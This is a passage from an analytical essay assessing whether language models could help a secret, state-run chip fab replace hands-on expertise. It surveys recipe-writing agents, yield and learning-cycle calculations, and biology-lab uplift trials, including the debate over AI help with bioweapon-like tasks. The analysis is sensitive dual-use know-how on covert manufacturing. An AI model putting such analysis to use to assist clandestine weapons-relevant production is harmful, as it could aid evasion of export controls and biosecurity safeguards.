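Code for the machines is harder to learn from public sources. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Code Generation for Semiconductor Equipment Control from Developer Utterances with LLMs*, studied the language that controls equipment for testing finished chips. They used 271 private examples, each pairing a request with the correct code. With no examples in the prompt, two in-house models reproduced the correct code less than 2% of the time. Adding a few similar examples raised this to 28–29%, and having the models also write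 themselves background notes, working from easy examples to hard ones, raised it to 32–33%.

Exact reproduction is a strict standard, since two different programs can do the same job. In one case GPT-4.1 described the right sequence of operations but invented plausible commands. So the models seem to have lacked the machines' proprietary command language more than the engineering ideas. Manuals normally explain that language, but a secret fab with second-hand machines might not have them.

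### Finding faults

Diagnosing faults demands more judgement than writing code. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes an assistant built for the Infineon laboratory that examines failed chips. A language model breaks an engineer's question into steps, searches the company's database of past cases and its internal wiki, and can run image-checking software. The developers report that it works reliably on the company's systems.

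They also report that the models copied irrelevant details, such as old job numbers, from worked examples in the prompt. The version that planned ahead proposed steps that only a person could carry out, such as manual electrical tests. More importantly, the assistant draws its answers from what Infineon's engineers have already found out, and a new fab has no such archive.

Machine logs are easier for a newcomer to get. *SemiFA* (2026) describes agents that write failure reports using live data from the fab's equipment. The system reads the data through a standard protocol that every major equipment maker supports, so anyone who owned suitable machines could connect them in the same way. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) describes an adapted language model that predicts etch depth at 89 points on a wafer, using only data that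 the machine records during the etch. A tool like this could reduce the need for measurements and reveal when a machine is drifting, but engineers would still have to find out why.

Wong's evidence for doing without experts is also about diagnosis. Wong's group trained a model on simulated gallium oxide diodes. It worked very well on other simulated diodes but gave absurd answers for real ones, including layers metres thick. Adding noise to the training data made its answers more sensible. A later version learned which features of the electrical curves mattered, and did about as well on real diodes as one that used features chosen by an expert. This is a real success on physical devices, but the group first needed expertise to calibrate its simulator against published values and a measured curve, and a diode is far simpler than a chip.

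### A language model at a real machine

In the experiment closest to fab work, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026, *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*) used a language model, mostly Claude Fable 5.1, to write recipes for a sputtering machine, which knocks atoms off a solid target so that they settle on a surface. Fabs deposit metal films this way. The recipes were for an X-ray mirror made of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers on glass, with each pair 6.85 nm thick. The researchers gave the model the target, the pressure, the gas flows and the deposition rates from the laboratory's archive. A mirror passed if the average thickness of its pairs was within 3% of the target thickness.

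The first two mirrors missed their target by about 20% because carbon was building up about 30% faster than the archived data showed. After people measured the mirrors, the model calculated new rates and changed the timings. The next mirror missed by 2.3%, and the one after that by 0.8%. Using the model cost $42.28.

People who think AI removes the barrier would expect this result. The written record was wrong, and the model corrected for it after two rounds of measurement, without anyone who knew from experience how the machine behaved. But people chose the materials and settings, loaded the machine, made the measurements, and amended the instructions seven times, three of them to add process knowledge missing from the calibration record. The model also kept using a deposition time that left the bottom layer a third too thin, even after the measurements showed the shortfall.

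Penkov and colleagues planned to make a mirror from a human-written recipe as a control, but never did. Penkov discloses that he owns the company that sells the control software. The biggest difference from a fab is that the researchers could measure the result of this one process directly. Yanguas-Gil (2026) warns in a review of such systems, *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, that contamination or low yield in chip making can spread through several steps before anyone detects it.

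Older optimisation methods have also worked on real films, and their results can become explicit knowledge that other people can use. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes an experiment in which Bayesian optimisation controlled the growth of gallium oxide and the researchers extracted rules from its data. A person following the rules by hand nearly matched the optimiser after 58 runs. With further refinement the person beat it, scoring 163 against 182 on a measure of disorder where lower is better, according to Penkov and colleagues.

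Neither experiment made a transistor, so neither could measure chip yield. Chip makers may have run private tests on silicon wafers, since they rarely publish their process results.

### Steps that the machines cannot run

One objection is that a language model can propose steps that the fab's machines cannot carry out. Banad and Sharif (2026), in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing*, attribute this to training, which rewards outputs that resemble past examples even when they break the laws of physics or exceed a machine's limits. They argue that larger models will not fix this, and that a recipe that is 95% physically valid ruins the wafer, although a picture that is 95% realistic is still useful. The paper is an opinion article without experiments, and most of its detailed examples concern layouts and device designs rather than recipes.

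Banad and Sharif's solution is to couple the models to physics. They consider it weakest to generate many candidates and discard those a simulator rejects, because the model learns nothing from a rejection. They prefer to have the simulator steer the model while it generates, or to restrict the model to outputs that satisfy the rules by construction. Either way, engineers would still have to test each recipe independently before production. VPEvolve is a partial counterexample to the objection to filtering, since its notes cover rejected recipes too, and its results improved although the underlying model never changed.

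Impossible steps seem manageable. In the mirror experiment, the model could look up the machine's recipe language and submit drafts to an automatic checker before anything ran. The checker missed a wrong parameter name that stopped the first attempt, but the model later wrote recipes that ran to the end.

Recipes that run but give a bad result are harder to catch. The recipe for the mirrors that were 20% too thick passed the checker without a warning. Another time, the machine completed a full run with nothing loaded in it. Only measurements revealed these mistakes. AI may therefore reduce the need for people who know a machine's limits, but the fab would still need careful measurement and people who can tell when a measurement is wrong.

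### Data that fabs keep private

The other main objection is that the most useful data never leave the fabs. Wong gives three reasons why data are scarce. Companies treat their data as confidential, especially at advanced nodes. A process also produces few examples of defects, because it runs at low volume while its yield is poor and rarely fails once it matures. Linking a defect to its electrical effects would take three-dimensional images of the device, which are almost impossible to get in quantity.

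Even a fab's owner has little data on anything new. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* reports that clean data on each new stack of films are scarce, which makes predictions unreliable. Kanarik and colleagues say that one real etching experiment costs more than $1,000 and that engineers typically try about a hundred of the trillions of possible settings.

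The tests of AI systems reflect this shortage:

| System | Where its developers measured success | What they supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Etching algorithms | Simulated etching | The target; in the combined version, an engineer's early trials |
| Deposition agents (o3, GPT-5) | Simulated reactor | A short explanation of the technique |
| VPEvolve | Simulated printing | Process manuals, guidance and a finished process model |
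| TcadGPT | Written questions and a syntax check | Public manuals and textbooks |
| Micius-Flash | Question sets and software tasks | Reference works, code and expert-reviewed scenarios |
| Code for chip testers | Match with engineers' own code | 271 private examples |
| Infineon's assistant | Answers to failure-analysis questions | The company's case database and wiki |
| Mirror-making agent | Real films on glass | Archive data, fixed settings and repeated corrections to its instructions |

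The two systems closest to a chip company's daily work, the tester-code system and Infineon's assistant, depend most on private records. Systems that rely mainly on public material have succeeded at answering questions and in simulations, which is weaker evidence that they would help a fab with no records of its own.

The best reply is that another fab's data would be less useful than they seem. Banad and Sharif note that fab data shift whenever a chamber, a machine or a consumable material changes, so settings from one production line are only a starting point for another. A secret fab mainly has to learn how its own machines behave, which it can measure itself. The mirror experiment worked this way. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) proposes a similar approach for a type of deep etching, tuning a simulator to a few cross-section images.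 Small amounts of data can be quite useful in simulation too. After training on 25 simulated transistors, one of Wong's models predicted the current in others fairly closely, though it predicted some other properties less accurately.

This reply applies better to machine settings than to the order of the steps. CXMT reportedly could not assemble a complete list of steps from its recruits' memories, and none of the AI systems tested here had to produce one. For processes of 500 nm and above, public documents like Stanford's already contain the full list, and AI could plausibly help a team adapt it to different machines. Below 100 nm the full list is usually a trade secret, so a model has little more information to draw on than an engineer does. A more capable model might work out a sequence from physics and published studies of finished chips. That would challenge the barrier much more strongly,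 and it could be tested by running the sequence on real wafers.

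## How high a yield is needed and how fast it can be learned

Engineers at a secret fab with a complete list of process steps, whether from documents, recruits or a language model, still have to produce working chips. How much know-how this takes depends on what share of the chips must work and how quickly the engineers can reach that share.

### The yield that a maker without customers needs

Commercial fabs seek high yields because every defective die raises the cost of the working ones. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing*, divide the cost of a wafer by the number of working dies on it, so a fab that loses 20% of its dies pays 25% more for each good one than if every die worked. A secret fab making chips for its own government has no competitors to undercut it, so it can accept a poor yield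 as long as it gets enough chips from the wafers it can process.

Chip size matters most here. The table compares a 0.1 cm² chip, such as a simple controller, with an 8 cm² AI accelerator. It uses the Poisson formula and, for clustered defects, the negative binomial formula with α = 2.

| Defects per cm² | Small chip, Poisson | Large chip, Poisson | Large chip, clustered | Large chip, clustered, with spare circuits |
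|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | practically 0 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.03% | 4% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 45% | 51% | 83% |

A fab with five defects per square centimetre would produce almost no working accelerators, but most of its small chips, such as controllers, would work. Someone who wanted only controllers would therefore need little skill at removing random defects.

Spare circuits raise the yield because an accelerator consists largely of identical cores. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 cores, and Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on, so up to 12 can be faulty. For the last column, I assume that such cores fill three-quarters of the die and that the circuits in the remaining 2 square centimetres must be perfect. The yield in that column therefore depends almost entirely on those 2 square centimetres.

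A 300 mm wafer holds about 65 dies of 8 square centimetres, so a 4% yield gives two or three working chips per wafer. A government that wanted 10,000 accelerators from a fab starting 100 wafers a month would wait more than 50 years at a 0.2% yield, a little over three years at 4%, and about six months at 25%. The real waits would be longer, because some wafers break or are ruined during processing and some good dies fail in packaging. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) reports that the average share of wafers surviving the whole process ranged from below 80% to above 95% across the plants it studied.

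The designer can also lower the yield that the fab needs. An accelerator split into eight dies of 1 square centimetre would lose far less silicon to each defect. At one defect per square centimetre, 37% of those dies would work even if defects did not cluster. If the maker tested them before assembly, it would get about 29 complete sets from each wafer, as many as it would get from single large dies at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. But the split chip needs an assembly process with its own know-how, and links between dies are slower than wiring within one.

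### Getting from no yield to some

Every figure in the table is for a process that already works. The yield chapter of a 2003 industry roadmap, posted by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018), also assumes a working baseline process and covers only the ramp that follows. A team of newcomers would have to create that baseline, and know-how may matter most at that stage.

Yield can't be used to measure progress while it is zero. If a process has 20 separate faults that each kill every die, fixing 19 of them still leaves the yield at zero. Experienced engineers know which faults to expect. A team without such engineers needs test patterns for each part of the process, like those on Berkeley's test chip, which give useful results even when every chip on the wafer fails.

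Established firms also get stuck at this stage. Bohn cites a new product whose overall yield stayed close to zero for several months. Appleyard and colleagues compared eight processes for the same memory chip, using real yields and an assumed wafer cost to calculate each one's loss per chip relative to the best. In its second month, one process was losing $1,466 on a chip that would have cost about $15 with perfect yield, which implies a yield of around 1%.

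That process recovered quickly. Its loss per chip fell below $9 by the seventh month, rose to $51 in the ninth, and disappeared by the eleventh, when the process had the best yield of the group. A process that barely works can therefore become an excellent one within a year. But this company already made memory chips, and the comparison began at the start of production, after the company had got its first chips to work.

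### The learning cycle

Once some chips work, engineers raise the yield by repeating a learning cycle. They run wafers, measure them, find a fault and change the process. A simple way to model this is to suppose that each cycle removes the same share of the defects that remain. This is in line with work on waste reduction by Zangwill and Kantor, which Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, summarise as saying that each halving of waste takes a roughly constant amount of effort. The number of cycles is then

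n = ln(D₀/D₁) / −ln(1 − r)

where D₀ is the defect density at the start, D₁ is the target, r is the share of remaining defects that one cycle removes, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose r is 20%. Cutting defect density tenfold, say from 1 defect per square centimetre to 0.1, then takes about ten cycles. If a cycle lasts 25 days, which only a short flow with few delays would allow, the fab needs about 8.5 months. If it lasts 100 days, which is more realistic for a modern flow, the fab needs 2.8 years.

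If better diagnosis makes each cycle as effective as two, each removes 36% of the defects (20%, then 20% of the rest). The fab then needs about five cycles, and both times halve, to roughly four months and 1.4 years.

AI advice would mainly reduce the number of cycles needed. A model that picks better experiments or recognises a fault sooner gets more improvement from each round of wafers, but a furnace step still takes the same number of hours. AI can shorten a cycle somewhat, for example by predicting a measurement that engineers would otherwise make.

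Much of a cycle is waiting, though, and good management can reduce it. Reliable Plant's *The new economics of semiconductor manufacturing* describes a fab that cut the time from blank wafer to finished wafer by 67% in seven months. A secret fab could also shorten its cycles by leaving its machines idle more of the time. In the simplest model of a queue, a batch spends 1/(1 − u) times its processing time at a machine that is busy for a share u of the time. That is ten times the processing time if the machine is 90% busy, but only 1.4 times if it is 30% busy. Commercial fabs keep their machines as busy as they can to recover the cost of buying them, so their cycles are much longer than the processing requires.

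A drawback of small fabs is that they may have only one machine of each kind, so the line stops when that machine breaks. American Affairs points out that large fabs can keep spares at little extra cost. TSMC describes cycle times as long in its smallest class of fab, which starts about 10,000 wafers a month, and short in its largest, which starts more than 100,000. TSMC has an interest in praising large fabs, but no rival of its size disputes the point about spare machines.

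### What real fabs show

A few yield histories allow a rough check on the illustration. Bohn cites a product whose overall yield rose 14-fold in two years, counting from the earliest prototypes. If it rose from 5% to 70%, its defects per die fell about eightfold. With each cycle cutting defects by 20%, that would take nine or ten cycles of about 11 weeks each.

Yields of memory chips improved more slowly in the late 1970s. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) cites an estimate that American and Japanese firms both began making the 16-kilobit chip at a yield of about 2% in 1978, and that by 1982 the Americans had reached 26% and the Japanese 39%. By the Poisson formula, defects fell only three- to fourfold over those four years. The estimate comes from a model fitted to market data, because firms kept their yields secret.

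Irwin and Klenow studied 32 companies that sold memory chips on the open market, using quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 covering seven generations of chip. They had no cost data, so they inferred each firm's costs from the market price and the firm's share of sales. Costs fell by about 20% each time a firm's cumulative experience doubled, with estimates ranging from 10% to 27% across generations.

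This 20% means much slower improvement than the 20% in the illustration, because each doubling requires making as many chips as have been made so far. At that rate, a tenfold fall in cost takes a little over ten doublings, or about 1,300 times the initial output. A fab that had finished its first 100 wafers and started 100 more each month would need over a century to get there.

Production volume rises along with other things, such as time and engineering effort, so it is hard to tell how much learning comes from volume itself. If all of it did, small secret fabs would make almost no progress. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady trend over time, the average learning rate hardly changed, but the rate for the 1-megabit chip fell from 18% to 1% and the rate for the 16-megabit chip from 16% to 7%. A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the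 Life Cycle*, finds that learning is weaker after accounting for firms that make several products at once, and that it is strongest at the start of a product's life, which is where a secret fab would be.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) comes closer to an answer because it uses defect densities from inside the fabs in the Berkeley benchmarking study. Appleyard and colleagues, who report on the same research, list 36 new processes at 18 fabs. Production volume alone did not explain how fast defects fell. They fell faster where managers assigned more engineers to experiments and organised problem-solving. Hatch and Mowery conclude that learning comes from deliberate activity and is not a by-product of making chips.

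They also found that firms did better with a dedicated development fab, especially if it was close to the main factory and had the same equipment. Some of what engineers learn in one building applies only there and is lost when the process moves.

These results favour a secret fab more than the volume studies do. It would develop and make its chips in one building, on one set of machines, so it would lose nothing in moving the process to another site. Hatch and Mowery found that a new process draws scarce engineers away from existing ones, but a secret fab would have no older products to look after. Low volume is also normal during development. Appleyard and colleagues say a full-scale fab may process up to ten times as many wafers as the development fab that feeds it.

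Fabs that started a process with a very high defect density found it hard to catch up with the leaders, and the gap was harder to close for features below 1 micrometre. The memory process that went from a 1% yield to the best in its group was an exception. The documents that accompany a process usually leave out failed experiments, so a team working from documents alone would use some of its cycles repeating them.

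The National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) reports that Mowery, who continued this research, told a workshop that large advances in chip manufacturing had accompanied the use of information technology. That supports the hope that AI would raise the gain per cycle. But all these studies are more than twenty years old, so none could measure how language models affect a fab's yield.

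### When changing the process slows the learning

Better suggestions don't always speed up learning. Terwiesch and Xu distinguish between learning to carry out a recipe properly and changing the recipe. In their model, a fab's knowledge grows with the effort it puts into learning and shrinks with each change, because a change makes some of what the engineers have learned irrelevant. They compare this to a pianist moving from a piece they have practised to a harder one.

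They use the model to explain Intel's practice of copying a working line in every detail. In the model, freezing the recipe for a while is the best policy when a firm understands its process poorly at first, the process is hard to improve, and the product will sell for only a short time. Intel's history is consistent with this. Yield dropped when Intel moved its 1-micrometre process from development to volume production without copying everything. On its 0.5-micrometre process, which it copied exactly, yield kept improving from where the development fab had left off.

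A secret fab would meet most of these conditions, since its team would start with little understanding of a complex process. If the engineers accepted every change an AI model proposed, they could keep undoing their own progress. They would do better to use the model to find out why the current recipe is failing, and change only what clearly needs changing.

A secret fab would face less commercial pressure during its ramp, however. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) models the choice between running experiments and running products. Experiments use capacity when new chips sell for the highest prices, but knowledge gained early is worth more than knowledge gained later. A fab that sells nothing gives up no revenue by experimenting, so it could use nearly all its early wafers for experiments. It could also run its machines more slowly, which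 reduces defects in the model.

### The disadvantages of being small and alone

Most chip makers learn a great deal from one another. Irwin and Klenow estimate that a firm learned about a third as much from a chip made by another company as from one of its own. Because other companies together made so many more chips, the average firm learned more from their production than from its own. This helped newcomers, and seven firms successfully entered the market for 64-kilobit chips without having made the previous generation.

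It is unclear how the knowledge spread. Irwin and Klenow list engineers changing jobs, joint ventures, and conversations between engineers at different firms as possibilities, but could not tell which was responsible. More recently, Goldberg, Juhász and their co-authors also estimated large spillovers between countries, and thought that customers and suppliers who work with several chip makers probably carried much of the knowledge. They add that firms share it deliberately and can stop. A secret fab would have no outside customers, and its suppliers couldn't help with problems they didn't know about. It could hire engineers, but Appleyard and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the skill of introducing a process seemed to belong to organisations more than to individuals.

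A company with several fabs can also share solutions among them. Campbell's *Japanese and U.S. Semiconductor Firms Bridging the Knowing-Doing Gap on the Shopfloor* describes an etch engineer in Japan who routinely reports unfamiliar defects to headquarters. In his experience, someone in the company has already solved about half of them. One engineer's impression is weak evidence, but a lone fab would have to solve that half again itself. An AI model could supply the missing solutions only where someone has published them.

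Having few wafers is a separate handicap, and Bohn's study shows how large it can be. He obtained the yields of individual wafers from five high-volume plants. Engineers at such plants usually test a change by splitting a batch, typically running 12 wafers on the new recipe and 12 on the old one.

Small improvements are hard to detect because wafers differ even when engineers treat them alike. After a product's first year, most successful changes raise its yield by 0.5 to 3%. Within a single batch, the standard deviation of wafer yields averaged between 9% and 39%, depending on the plant and the date. Bohn simulated thousands of split-batch tests by drawing samples from the real data. With 12 wafers on each side, engineers would have missed a 3% improvement between 19% and 41% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With three wafers on each side, they would usually have missed even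 a 10% improvement in at least one test out of six.

Bohn also calculated that plants would need between 41 and 630 batches for a 90% chance of recognising a 1% improvement. A plant that starts 20 batches of a product each week could finish in between two weeks and seven months. A secret fab that starts 100 wafers a month, or four batches, would need between ten months and 13 years, and could do nothing else in that time.

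More capable AI would not remove this limit. If a model proposed a change that raised yield by 1%, a small fab would have no practical way to check. If the fab adopted such changes without checking them, it would also adopt some harmful ones.

### What a small fab can recover

A secret fab could stop before the improvements get that small, because small improvements matter most to a company that already makes good chips and wants to make them more cheaply. At one defect per square centimetre, with clustering, removing 20% of the defects raises the yield of the large chip from 4% to 5.7%. This relative gain of about 40% would be detectable through most of the noise that Bohn measured.

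The engineers can also learn more from each wafer by printing test circuits on it instead of products. At a 4% yield, 12 wafers of large dies contain about 30 working chips, and chance alone would change that number by almost a fifth. The same wafers printed with 0.1-square-centimetre test circuits would show nearly 8,000 failures. Differences between wafers would still make the comparison less precise, but counting error would hardly matter.

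A short test run saves the most time. Engineers send wafers through only the part of the flow they are studying, for example depositing a metal film, printing lines in it, etching it and checking electrically for breaks. A run of 40 steps might take ten days where the full flow takes 100. Suppose, for illustration, that short runs can expose 80% of a fab's defects and that the other 20% appear only in the full flow. If every run of either kind removes 20% of the defects it can expose, and the fab runs both kinds side by side, cutting total defects tenfold takes about a year, compared with 2.8 years using full runs alone. The saving depends heavily on the 80% figure, which would be lower for a modern process because more of its defects come from steps that interact across the flow.

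Another method is to test several changes at once. Three changes give eight possible combinations, and a batch of 24 wafers can have three wafers of each. Each change is then present on 12 wafers and absent from 12, so engineers learn as much about it as they would from a whole batch devoted to it, and they can also see whether two changes affect each other. But experimental batches need special treatment at certain steps, and one of Bohn's informants thought that plants mishandled up to a third of them for this reason. A secret fab would run mostly experimental batches at first, so software that controls the machines and tracks each wafer could help a good deal here.

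Parallel experiments give engineers more information per cycle, but when one fault hides another, they can't see the second until they have fixed the first and run new wafers through the full flow. The length of that flow limits how quickly they can find such faults, and extra engineers or better advice can do little to speed this up.

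## Whether AI advice can stand in for hands-on experience

Calculations about learning cycles depend on someone being able to run each experiment properly and tell a real result from a botched one. People normally learn to do this by working in a fab. If a language model could teach these skills through text and images, a secret fab could staff its line with people who had never handled a wafer.

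Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of AI advice in a fab, with either novices or trained engineers. The closest evidence comes from trials in biology laboratories, which researchers ran because they worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. These trials are only an analogy for chip making, but they measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than similar people do without it.

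### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest trial so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI, while the others could also use the best language models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone had safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models. They then got a goal for each task and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the rest alone.

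Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that resembles the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the core sequence, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 12% | 27% |
| Completing the core sequence, actual | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
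| Growing cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI made no measurable difference to the main result. It may have helped with growing cells, where the difference between the AI group and the other participants just missed statistical significance overall but was significant among those who attended regularly. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

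Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making novices anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely. The researchers pooled the tasks because so few people had finished the core sequence. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing it.

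The result for growing cells counts against the view that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. The work requires sterile handling and recognizing whether cells are healthy, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the people who had only the internet succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey this kind of skill better than text.

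### Bad advice or untrained hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, that it is at most half right to say the models gave good advice and the novices lacked the manual skill to follow it. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND read the chat transcripts and notebooks of the participants who had AI, concentrating on a task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and then joining them.

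The original analysis counted 56 people as having asked for the right pieces. Many of them had in fact asked for several, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 77 people in the AI group:

- 17 never asked for any materials.
- 31 used the wrong pieces or the wrong method in their final attempt.
- 17 had a workable plan but failed at the bench.
- 12 succeeded.

Bad plans stopped nearly twice as many people as bad handling did, although some people with bad plans would no doubt have failed at the handling too. Of those with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. If everyone who asked for materials had had a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who found a workable plan were presumably more capable than the rest.

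A person can choose the pieces at a computer, so the models' mistakes were failures of explicit knowledge, which better training can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. On this evidence, current models could do more for a novice than the models in the trial did.

But the novices mostly missed bad advice in 2025 that a trained biologist would probably have spotted. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them. Newcomers running a fab would have the same trouble spotting a plausible but wrong recipe, and they would wait much longer to learn that it was wrong.

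### Results with newer models

Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to one of the trial's authors in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Yet participants in the AI group, who could use o3, completed the core sequence no more often than the others. A model's high scores on written questions are evidently a poor guide to what a novice will achieve in the lab.

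Most of the stronger results since then also come from written work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a comparison of people without a scientific background who wrote plans for a virology experiment. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). If a tenth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about a third of the AI group would have.

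AISI also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and describes no comparison group. Keener people may have both used the model more and worked harder, and Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavy use and success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos that compared AI against internet access alone, but with about ten people it was too small to show a significant difference.

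No randomised laboratory trial with models from 2026 appears to be public, but there are newer tests of the models on their own, and two of them point to the same weakness. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. It gave AI agents everything the laboratory knew at the time and asked them to commit to the next experiment. It then scored the agents on criteria based on what each laboratory had actually decided. The two best agents, which ran on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had not used it.

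The tests in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which ask models to reason about and modify laboratory procedures, showed a similar pattern. The models were better at drawing conclusions from evidence than at judging which approach an expert would think most likely or best. Reilly and colleagues work for a company that wants partners for this kind of testing, and a laboratory's actual decision is not always the only good one. Even so, choosing the next experiment is the skill that would save a secret fab the most learning cycles. Models seem to choose experiments best when engineers give them a numerical target, as in the etching and film-growing experiments, and less well when they have to decide what is worth investigating.

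OhmyNews' *천재의 시대는 끝나고 AI 장비의 시대가 온다* (2026), a column in Korean, describes LabOS, a system from researchers at Princeton and Stanford that tries to get around the limits of text. The user wears glasses that film the work and display a model's warnings before mistakes happen. According to the column, complete beginners produced data after a week that a Stanford professor could not tell from an experienced researcher's. The column describes no comparison group, so the claim is weak evidence. The approach still deserves attention because real-time correction is much of what an apprentice gets from a mentor.

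### The dispute over the barrier in biology

Specialists in biological weapons were arguing about tacit knowledge long before these trials. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the need for it is a strong barrier. She studied past weapons programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that they were slow and costly and rarely met their sponsors' expectations, however much they spent. She attributes this to living organisms, which are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so developers depend heavily on specialised experience. She regards the lack of such expertise as the greatest obstacle. She also argues that expertise is useful only in an organisation that lets people work together and learn from each other, so hiring a few specialists isn't enough.

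In a 2025 RAND paper, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that safety assessments of AI are too reassuring because they wrongly assume that making a biological weapon takes skills nobody can put into words. They cited a Norwegian extremist who taught himself to make explosives for a 2011 attack, and noted that scientists have already written down how to construct pathogens in considerable detail. They then listed the elements such a project needs to succeed and judged that three language models from 2024 could describe them well enough to guide a user.

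The two sides partly address different questions. Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence concerns programmes that tried to produce reliable weapons, while Brent and McKelvey ask whether one capable person could complete one difficult procedure. Their example from Norway is also subject to selection bias, since people who fail at such projects seldom become known, and working with explosives leaves more room for error than working with living cells.

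Revill and Jefferson hold that information technology has eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge but not all of them. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge* explains why some might survive. It stresses muscle memory and the senses, which people train at a bench beside someone more experienced.

The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports both sides. Many novices learned to grow cells from videos, which supports Brent and McKelvey because that skill was supposedly unteachable. Ouagrham-Gormley's view is supported by the more than 90% of participants who failed to complete three tasks in a row. However, participants had only 39 part-time sessions over eight weeks, 156 hours in total, or about a month of full-time work. A government that wanted a secret fab would give its staff years to learn.

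### Putting experts' unspoken rules into words

A language model can also help by writing down the rules experts seem to follow, based on what they do rather than on their explanations. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using maths tutoring, where the task was to reply to a primary-school pupil who had just made a mistake.

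The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 examples of such mistakes, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's reply. The model listed the steps that the experts appeared to take. The researchers compared this list with a three-step guide that an earlier team had built by interviewing four expert tutors. They recruited people online who had never tutored maths, in groups of 85 to 99, and gave them one of the guides or none. Each person replied to five pupils, and a language model scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they were.

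People without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With a guide based on interviews, they scored 0.43 below. With a guide that GPT-4o had drawn from examples of expert work, they did about as well as the experts and 0.52 points better than with the interview guide. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any examples did no better than the interview guide, so the extra gain came from the examples.

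The improvement was narrower than the paper's title suggests. The guide from the examples made replies more caring, but the gain in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. About 60% of the novices who read its advice to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort opened with something like "Good try". The guide from the interviews listed encouragement as one of many options, although the experts gave it habitually. Anyone could copy this habit once somebody pointed it out, which makes it what Harry Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. The experiment did not test physical skill or knowledge held by a group.

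There is also some doubt about the scoring, because the model's ratings agreed fairly well with those of experienced tutors overall but only moderately on usefulness. When the researchers repeated the first part of the study with a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, its guides did not help.

In chip making, the equivalent would be to give a model records of how experienced engineers responded to hundreds of faults and have it write a guide for newcomers. A working fab has such records, because its software stores who changed which recipe, when, and what happened to the wafers. A new secret fab would have none. Its owner could record the decisions of a few hired veterans, though collecting hundreds of examples that way would take a long time, or could steal another fab's records. The documents at issue in the trade-secret cases were mostly recipes and lists of steps. If models can extract working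 rules from ordinary shift logs and messages about faults, those become worth stealing too, and companies may guard them less carefully than recipes.

### From the biology laboratory to the fab

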